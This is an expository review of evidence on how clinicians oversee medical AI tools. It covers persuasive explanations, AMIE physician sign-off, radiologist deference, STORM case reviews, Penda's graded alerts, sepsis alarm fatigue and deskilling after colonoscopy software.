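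### Explanations that persuade

An early test, done before language models were common in medicine, gave little support to the idea that doctors are better able to spot a tool's mistakes when they know why it gave its answer. Regulators often rely on this idea when they treat explanations as a safeguard. In the test, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 clinicians cases covering the same three conditions as the later study of withheld predictions. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the AI's predictions.

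Without AI, clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0% accurate. An ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. A model deliberately given a systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. The small improvement from adding explanations to the biased model could be due to chance, though the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to 7 points. Explanations did not restore clinicians' accuracy even though, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they showed the biased models relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

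Language models can now write fluent reasons for their advice, which may make matters worse. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked 257 Chinese medical students to choose the right drug out of five in 15 exam cases. The students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, and then divided the points again. Some students saw a single recommendation and others saw the AI's top two drugs with a probability for each. Half of each group also received a written explanation. On average, students ended up giving the correct drug these probabilities:

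| Form of advice | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single drug | 89.0% | 10.4% |
| Single drug with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% |
| Two drugs with probabilities and explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% |

Averaged over both forms of advice, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the students gained 3.3 points overall. A hospital that wants better decisions on average therefore has a reason to show explanations, but they weaken the doctor's review as a check on the AI's mistakes.

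Wrong advice from the AI most affected students who had been right at first. After it contradicted them, they gave the correct drug a probability of 35.7% when the advice came without an explanation and 21.3% when it came with one. They had all recorded their own judgement beforehand, but this did not protect them from being misled.

Khanna and colleagues think explanations mislead because a language model's reasons sound equally convincing whether its answer is right or wrong. A person's hesitation or vague argument can be a warning sign. Students who received explanations changed their answers as if the AI were right 79% of the time, even when its advice was wrong.

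The researchers also conclude that giving probabilities makes the harm from explanations worse, because explanations lowered students' performance by 6.6 points when the AI gave probabilities and by 3.1 when it gave a single drug. That difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the results in the table look more favourable to probabilities. When the AI was wrong, students who saw probabilities did better than those who saw a single drug, with or without an explanation. They did somewhat worse when it was right, which suggests that probabilities made them rely on the AI less in general.

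One proposal is to show explanations only when the AI is highly confident. Khanna and colleagues calculate that this would do more good than always showing them, but they did not test it with students. The proposal would also fail whenever the AI is confidently wrong.

A doctor can check some parts of an explanation more easily than others. In one of the exam cases, the AI's explanation listed a patient's cholesterol and triglyceride levels and then gave reasons for choosing atorvastatin over fenofibrate. A doctor can compare the numbers with the laboratory report in seconds, but judging the reasons requires knowing the guideline, which may be just what the doctor is unsure about. A short list of the inputs and their dates could therefore be a better safeguard than a page of reasoning, though neither experiment tested one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge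 for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way for developers to check whether explanations inform doctors or merely reassure them. The researchers secretly replaced the explanations in ten cases with false ones. If false explanations make doctors as confident as real ones do, the real ones are not helping them judge the advice.

### Keeping or deleting the AI's result

Doctors may be less willing to reject a tool's output if the patient's file will record the rejection. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, using chest X-rays from 90 patients, half of whom had lung cancer. Radiologists read all 90 on four occasions, at least a month apart, and said whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. On three of those occasions, they also saw results from an invented AI, which was wrong about 12 patients.

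Before one session, the researchers said that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and before another that someone would delete them. In the final session, the results would stay in the file and a box marked the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal. For the 12 patients about whom the AI was wrong, the error rates were:

| | Cancers missed (AI said "normal") | Unneeded scans recommended (AI said "abnormal") |
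|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists recommended fewer unneeded scans when they thought the AI's result would be deleted. They also missed fewer cancers, but that difference was not statistically significant. This fits Bernstein and colleagues' view that agreeing with the AI feels legally safer when its result is on record.

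The evidence is thin, because the analysis covered only five radiologists. Together they made 40 readings in which the AI raised a false alarm, so the gap between 86.0% and 80.5% amounts to about two readings. The box may have helped too, but its session always came last, when the radiologists had already seen the same X-rays three times. Each of these arrangements prevented far less harm than the wrong advice caused.

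Deleting results would also have a serious drawback, because without the tool's outputs a hospital can't tell whether doctors override the right ones, and an injured patient may be unable to find out what the doctor saw. A hospital could instead store the outputs in a separate log for checking quality, but courts in some places might still be able to demand it. Hospitals could also reassure doctors that a justified override will not count against them, as Omeljančiuk and colleagues recommend. Nobody in the radiology experiment faced a real lawsuit, so it can't show how much this promise would help.

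### Signing off after an AI interview

Some systems interview the patient, propose a diagnosis and treatment, and then send these to a physician for approval. Google designed a version of its medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) to work this way. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) calls this asynchronous oversight, because the physician can review the case after the interview has ended.

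AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history by text chat but must not give the patient a diagnosis or individual advice. A second program checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that break this rule. AMIE then writes a note in the format doctors commonly use, with sections for the patient's account, measurements and test results, likely diagnoses, and a plan. It also drafts a message telling the patient what to do next.

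The physician sees the full conversation, the note and the draft message side by side, and can edit the note and the message. They then either approve the message or arrange to speak to the patient. No diagnosis or treatment reaches the patient until the physician has decided.

Vedadi and colleagues tested the design with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career physicians and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. Experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had done the interviews. They approved AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

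The study supports the physicians' review less strongly than it supports AMIE. Independent raters judged that the reviewing physicians' edits improved the diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Physicians also approved 56 messages, but AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in only 49 scenarios, so at least 7 approved cases had a wrong leading diagnosis. In 6 of the 11 scenarios where the leading diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

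The physicians consistently corrected facts AMIE had made up, probably because they could compare the note with the conversation. They were better at catching errors that contradicted something they could see, like the intensive care doctors who stopped extreme doses. They also found a medically important reason to change the plan in half of AMIE's cases. Some may have tidied the notes in ways the raters did not value, so the ratings may understate how much the review helped.

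Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing a case than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. In interviews, they said the work still took considerable effort, partly because AMIE's notes were long. They also wanted easier ways to contact patients or move them to more urgent care. The comparison makes AMIE look better than it should, because the clinicians had no training in interviewing by text without giving advice.

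*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. A hundred adults chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. Unlike in the actor study, a physician watched each conversation live, ready to stop it, and AMIE could discuss possible diagnoses with the patient.

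The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation, but they interjected three times, once to correct AMIE about the date of an operation. Even if none of 100 conversations needs stopping, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints.

Clinicians were supposed to read AMIE's summary before seeing each patient, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they reported that they had not had the chance. Research staff had to email the summaries because AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. Physician review fails as a safeguard if the document arrives late or in the wrong place. Brodeur and colleagues did not give the clinicians AMIE's treatment plans, so the study can't show whether physicians would have caught a bad prescription.

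A larger study may provide more evidence. In *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a randomised trial with Included Health, an American provider, that will compare care using Google's AI with standard care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the trial as ongoing. To test physicians' review as well as the AI, the researchers would have to report how often physicians changed the AI's proposals and whether the changes improved them.

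### Checks on the drug itself

A correct diagnosis can still lead to a harmful prescription. Five further checks apply to the drug, and most do not depend on the prescribing doctor noticing a problem.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Evidence with software advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose limit | A dose outside the safe range | A normal dose of the wrong drug | Partly tested, in simulated prescribing |
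| List of excluded drugs | Any software prescription for a listed drug | Errors with permitted drugs | In use in Utah, without a comparison |
| Pharmacist's check | Interactions, duplicates, unsuitable doses | A wrong diagnosis that fits the prescription | In use in Utah, without a comparison |
| Required reason for an override | Careless departures from the tool | Careless agreement with it | Disputed, with indirect evidence against it |
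| Follow-up | Side effects and lack of response | Treatment the patient never needed | Part of the warfarin trial, but not tested separately |

A dose limit is a fixed rule that blocks or flags a dose that is unsafe for the patient's age, weight or kidney function. A limit could have stopped the extreme doses that some physicians let through in the intensive care simulation. But doctors may come to rely on such limits, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment relied on alerts, and miss what the rules don't cover. The screen should therefore show which checks the system has not done, for example because the patient's weight is missing. Overly strict limits delay treatment for patients who need unusual doses, and doctors learn to ignore constant warnings.

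Excluding some drugs from the software limits the harm a mistake can do, but it does not make mistakes less common. Utah's staged pilots exclude controlled substances partly for this reason. Patients who take an excluded drug get no benefit from the software, so which drugs to exclude should depend on how dangerous an error would be and how soon someone would notice it.

A pharmacist can check a prescription against independent information, such as a record of drugs prescribed by another doctor. However, a standard dose of an antibiotic looks correct to a pharmacist even if the patient has no infection. Including the reason for treatment and the relevant test results on the prescription would give the pharmacist more to check. The experiments on AI advice tested doctors or students working without a pharmacist, so they don't show how many of the remaining errors a pharmacist would find.

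Asking doctors for a reason makes them think before they override a tool, and their answers help the hospital find the tool's faults. But requiring reasons only for overrides favours the tool, as Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel warned, and the radiology experiment suggests that recording disagreement can itself discourage it. When the drug is dangerous, a hospital could ask for a brief reason whether the doctor follows the tool or overrides it. This is only a suggestion, and it would take more time.

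Follow-up works best when a test soon shows whether the treatment is right, as the INR does for warfarin. Asking about side effects can reveal harm from any drug, but a patient's improvement is weaker evidence that the drug was needed, since some patients would recover without it.

### One prescription from diagnosis to follow-up

Suppose a 71-year-old man arrives at a hospital with a cough, a slight fever and difficulty breathing. His physician examines him and records a 60% chance of pneumonia and a 50% chance of heart failure before opening the AI's output. With these estimates on record, the hospital can later check whether the AI changed her mind and whether it should have.

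The AI rates pneumonia as likely and COPD as unlikely, and withholds its prediction for heart failure. The screen shows heart failure as "not assessed" and prompts the physician for her own decision, so that she doesn't mistake the missing prediction for a negative one. She keeps her estimate of heart failure at 50% and orders a blood test for it. Asking for a separate decision is a plausible remedy for the missed treatments that Jabbour and colleagues found, but they did not test it.

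Next, the physician looks at the list of inputs instead of a written argument for pneumonia. She sees that the software used a chest X-ray from four months ago. She has it use today's X-ray, and it still rates pneumonia as likely. She has already seen today's X-ray herself, so she does not count the software's reading of it as entirely new evidence. She decides to treat for pneumonia while she waits for the blood test.

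The software proposes two antibiotics, one of them clarithromycin. The clarithromycin triggers a dose-limit warning because the patient's kidneys work poorly, so the physician lowers the dose. She signs the order, which lists suspected pneumonia as the reason and sets a review in two days.

The hospital pharmacist then finds in an outside dispensing record that the man takes warfarin, which nobody had entered on his chart. Clarithromycin can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. The physician chooses a different antibiotic, enters "on warfarin" as her reason for not following the proposal, and signs the new order. Because many antibiotics can affect warfarin, she also orders an INR test within the next few days. The hospital has excluded anticoagulants from the software's proposals, so a clinician will choose the new warfarin dose if the INR rises.

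At the two-day review, the physician checks the patient's breathing, side effects and test results. If they point to heart failure without an infection, she can stop the antibiotic and give a diuretic. If he had a viral infection and is already recovering, she may never learn that the AI was wrong about him. If the hospital compares the AI's predictions for many such patients with their final diagnoses, it might still discover that the AI diagnoses pneumonia too often.

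## What happens when these tools are used in routine care

Much of the evidence on how doctors respond to a tool's mistakes comes from experiments that lasted an hour or two. Hospital records cover years, so researchers can use them to see whether doctors come to trust a tool more, how many alerts they ignore, and sometimes whether patients do better. The main weakness of these records is that researchers often don't know which of the tool's outputs were wrong, because they didn't plant the errors as they would in an experiment.

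### Radiologists who came to agree with the software

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines an American hospital system that introduced software for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A wrong reading can lead directly to wrong treatment, because patients with a clot usually need anticoagulants, which would expose patients without one to a needless risk of bleeding. The software marks each CT scan as positive or negative. It moves positive scans to the top of the radiologist's queue and shows an orange alert.

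On average, radiologists agreed with 97% of the negative results and 84% of the positive ones. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. The shares of all scans suggest a simpler explanation:

| | Software: clot | Software: no clot |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist: clot | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| Radiologist: no clot | 1.7% | 87.8% |

Radiologists rejected about as many positive results as negative ones. The rejection rate was much higher for positive results only because the software gave so few of them, about one for every ten scans.

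Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's positive results in the first year of use and about 12% by the second year, after which the rate roughly levelled off. They may have learned that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues add that hospitals may encourage radiologists to agree with the software to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits.

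The overall rejection rate can't distinguish learning from deference. Suppose that 90 of every 100 positive results are correct and 10 are false alarms:

| Results rejected | First year | Second year, if radiologists learned | Second year, if they deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results (of 90) | 21 | 3 | 8 |
| False alarms (of 10) | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 12 |

Radiologists who learned would stop rejecting correct results but still catch false alarms. Those who deferred would reject fewer correct results but also fewer false alarms. Even deference might help patients overall, since in this example it means 13 fewer missed clots and five more false diagnoses.

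To find out which happened, the hospitals could ask experts to reread a sample of positive scans from both years without seeing the software's result or the original report. They would also need to check that the software had not become more accurate in the meantime. Rereading the scans would not show whether radiologists agreed with the software because they feared a lawsuit or because they trusted it too much. That would take a further comparison, for example between hospitals that keep the software's results on file and hospitals that don't.

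Follow-up scans give only weak evidence of whether radiologists were right to reject the software's positive results. When a patient had another scan within 30 days of a rejected result, the radiologist and the software both found a clot in 31% of cases and both found none in 65%. But few patients returned, and those who did may have had persistent symptoms. Clots can also form or dissolve within a month.

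Individual radiologists continued to differ widely. In the fifth year, those who disagreed most rejected about half of the positive results, up from about 30% in the second year. Some radiologists may have regained their independence after a period of deference. The increase could also be partly chance, because the typical radiologist read only about five of these scans a month and saw roughly seven positive results a year.

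Death rates and the share of scans on which radiologists diagnosed a clot were about the same before and after the hospitals introduced the software. The researchers have not yet estimated how much the software itself affected patients.

### A risk category that triggers a case review

Those radiologists could reject a result without discussing it with anyone. The US Veterans Health Administration took a different approach with its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM). The tool estimates the risk that a patient on opioid painkillers will have an overdose or a suicide-related event within a year, and labels it low, medium, high or very high. Since March 2018, medical centres have had to set up teams from several disciplines to review every patient in the very high category.

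The team looks at the patient's risk factors, prescriptions and protective measures, such as a supply of naloxone, which reverses an overdose. It then considers whether to change the treatment. The risk category determines which patients get a review, but clinicians still decide what to prescribe.

At first, "very high" meant the top 1% of patients nationally, with a predicted risk above 16.56%. The administration then extended the label to the top 5%, with a risk above 6.09%, at all 140 of its medical centres. It randomly assigned each centre to make the change in either February or August 2019. Two patients with the same predicted risk between the two cut-offs could therefore be labelled differently at different centres, which makes the trial an unusually direct test of the label's effect.

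In 2022, Strombotne, Legler and colleagues reported results for 44,042 such patients in *Effect of a Predictive Analytics-Targeted Program in Patients on Opioids*. Patients with the label had 22% lower odds of dying within about four months (95% confidence interval 6% to 35%). The researchers found no effect on recorded overdoses, falls, suicide-related events or other serious harms. They note that records can miss such events when patients go elsewhere for care, and that closer attention may lead staff to record more of them.

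The mortality result is encouraging but uncertain. Before adjustment, 6.9% of patients with the label died, compared with 6.7% of those without it. The benefit appeared only after the researchers adjusted for the date, the medical centre and differences between patients. Such adjustment is normal in this kind of trial, because patients with the label tend to enter later. But the researchers also added mortality as an outcome after the trial had begun, and described it as exploratory.

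It is also unclear how the label could have prevented so many deaths. Only 29.8% of patients with the label had a recorded case review, compared with 4.2% of the others. To explain the whole 22% reduction in deaths, the extra reviews would have had to prevent roughly four in five deaths among the extra patients reviewed, which is hard to believe. For the smallest reduction in the confidence interval, they would have had to prevent about one in five. The label may also have changed care without a formal review, or teams may have reviewed the patients in most danger first.

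Many centres struggled to review so many more patients, so requiring a review did not guarantee that one took place. According to *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool*, half of the centres had received a notice that they would get extra support and oversight if they completed too few reviews.

The wider mandate may have been dangerous for some patients. *Effect of a Veterans Health Administration mandate to case review patients* (Auty, Barr and Frakt, 2023) examined veterans newly diagnosed with opioid use disorder. According to Boston University's summary, 1.4% of the 28,251 patients died within 90 days, and the odds of death were 1.7 times as high in the group assigned to case review as in the control group. Among patients who had received an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds were 5.9 times those of the control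 group.

That last comparison is weak, because nobody randomised which patients lost their prescription, and doctors may have stopped opioids for the patients already doing worst. But a clinician who sees "very high risk" could plausibly stop the drug, and a dependent patient could then turn to more dangerous street drugs. STORM estimates the chance of an overdose, but not whether stopping the prescription would lower it.

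STORM is unusual in having been tested in a randomised trial. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* notes that few such systems have been validated, although STORM and the commercial system NarxCare are both used across the United States.

### Graded alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model in ordinary primary care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to check the officers' notes for mistakes.

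In the tool's first version, clinicians pressed a button to ask for feedback. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024. The advice followed local guidelines in 99% of cases, but clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The panel also found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and in 67 of these (58%) the harmful advice ended up in the final notes.

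Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 cases and found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of recommendations were harmful, as the panel's figures imply, the chance of finding no harmful ones in a random sample of 100 would be less than one in a thousand. The two groups of reviewers probably had different standards for harm, so a company's internal audit may not be enough to show that a tool is safe.

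The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines. It grades its concerns by colour. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared the final colour for each patient's treatment with the judgement of independent physicians:

| Final colour | Meaning | What the clinician has to do | Share with a treatment error |
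|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing | 33.6% |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | Nothing, but can open the advice | 54.0% |
| Red | Serious safety concern | Read and acknowledge the alert, then change the plan or leave it | 68.1% |

The colours were informative, but a third of green cases still had an error, so a clinician who took green as approval would often be wrong. Nearly a third of red cases had no treatment error, which suggests clinicians were sometimes right to leave a red alert unresolved.

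The developers needed several attempts to set the cut-off between yellow and red alerts. In early tests, the tool gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that were common in Penda's busy clinics. The developers relaxed this rule so that clinicians would not start ignoring alerts, but kept the red alert for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse.

For the study, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. It ran the tool silently for the others to record the alerts they would have received. At first, the alerts made little difference, and 35 to 40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. Penda then made the tool faster, coached its clinicians and told each of them how they compared with their colleagues. That share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

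After these changes, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In the first month, before the coaching, the reduction in treatment errors was only 4% and could have been due to chance. The effect of a tool can therefore depend heavily on how managers introduce it.

These figures warrant caution. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and pairs of physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. The physicians also rated visits from written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. Patients reported little difference. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to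 chance.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, including three of the same Penda researchers, then tested the second version at Penda's 16 clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed more than 9,000 of their patients in 2025. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports the trial. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a wrong prescription.

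Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert physicians rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group's notes as better than those in the control group's.

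Fewer errors did not lead to measurably better health, which is unsurprising because most patients in primary care recover even if their treatment is imperfect. If one treatment error in 50 leads to treatment failure, preventing seven errors per 100 visits, as in the earlier study, would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 patients. The trial was only large enough to detect a reduction of about ten per 1,000. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as hospital stays and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

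The tool also did little to change the habit of prescribing antibiotics for fever. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the control group received antibiotics, and the researchers found no significant difference in how often antibiotic use was correct. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents lower per patient with AI, which more than covered the language model's cost of four cents.

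Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts. They judged 92% at least mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Under-reliance therefore seems to have been more common than over-reliance. The trial offered no incentives to use the tool, whereas the earlier study coached clinicians and compared them with their colleagues.

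### Alarms that staff ignore or answer late

Sepsis alarms have a harder task than AI Consult because they must detect a few very sick patients among many who are not, early enough for treatment to help. An early version of the Epic Sepsis Model did this badly. Its developers trained it to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, so it could score well by detecting signs that clinicians were already treating it.

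In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays, excluding scores recorded after clinicians had intervened. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time (chance would be 50%), compared with the 76 to 83% that Epic had reported. The model raised an alarm for nearly one in five patients. Only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have to check about eight of them to find one case. The model also missed about two thirds of the patients with sepsis.

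A correct alarm is also of little use if it comes too late. In another evaluation of the first version across 145,885 hospital encounters, the median warning time was zero minutes.

Staff may also be slow to respond. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of a different system, TREWS, at five American hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whose alarm came before they had received antibiotics, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower if a clinician confirmed the alarm within three hours, after adjustment for how sick the patients were. This suggests that prompt responses save lives but doesn't prove it, because staff may have responded more slowly to patients with confusing symptoms or on overstretched wards, who could have done worse anyway. The study also had no randomised group without alarms.

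Newer evaluations show better results but still many false alarms. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model and found that a cut-off that catches 60% of cases produces four to eight alarms for each patient with sepsis. At MetroHealth, staff would get about 60 alarms per 1,000 patients, 48 of them false, and eight patients with sepsis would set off no alarm. Researchers at Northwell Health reviewed 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients, and found modest performance overall, according to TechTarget.

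Frequent false alarms lead to alert fatigue, in which staff dismiss warnings without considering them. This is an old problem with drug alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues (2018) studied three years of alerts at an American teaching hospital in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*. Doctors overrode about 73% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Across all types of alert, about 60% of overrides were appropriate, but this varied enormously:

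| Type of alert | Appropriate overrides |
|---|---|
| Duplicate drug | 98% |
| Allergy | 96.5% |
| Drug less suitable for the patient's age | 26.4% |
| Drug less suitable for the patient's kidney function | 2.2% |

Doctors were nearly always right to override alerts about duplicate drugs but nearly always wrong to override alerts about kidney function. A hospital would do better to remove most duplicate-drug alerts, which distract doctors needlessly, and make kidney alerts harder to miss. If it looked only at the overall override rate, it might instead tell doctors to take every alert more seriously. These findings come from one hospital whose alerts used fixed rules, so a machine-learning tool may produce a different pattern.

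### Do doctors lose skill?

Gitau warned that pathologists who use AI may lose the skill they need to spot its mistakes. Agweyu and colleagues raise the same concern about language models, citing *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues.

The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced software to highlight possible polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies that the doctors performed without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

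This fits a loss of skill, but other changes could also explain it. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with the software, so doctors may have been more rushed. The patients may also have differed. Even with the software, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before it arrived. Either doctors lost more skill than the software could make up for, or something else made adenomas harder to find or less common.

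Three months also seems a short time for doctors who have each performed thousands of colonoscopies to lose their skill. They may instead have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out. Regular sessions without the software might preserve a skill, but they would not help much if doctors pay less attention in those sessions.

At Penda, by contrast, clinicians with AI Consult seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool pointed them out, including mistakes in treatment. During the study by Korom and colleagues, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among these clinicians, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. They may partly have learned to write notes that the tool wouldn't flag, for example by always recording vital signs.

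The colonoscopy software points to a possible polyp while the doctor is still looking, so the doctor can search less carefully. AI Consult comments after the clinician has written something down, so the clinician still has to think first. This difference in timing may explain the contrasting results, but the studies also differed in their doctors, their tasks and how they measured skill.

A stronger test would randomise doctors to work with or without a tool for a year or more, then have both groups work without it on similar patients. If the tool had weakened doctors' skills, those who had used it would make more mistakes. Testing them again a few months later would show whether their skills had recovered.
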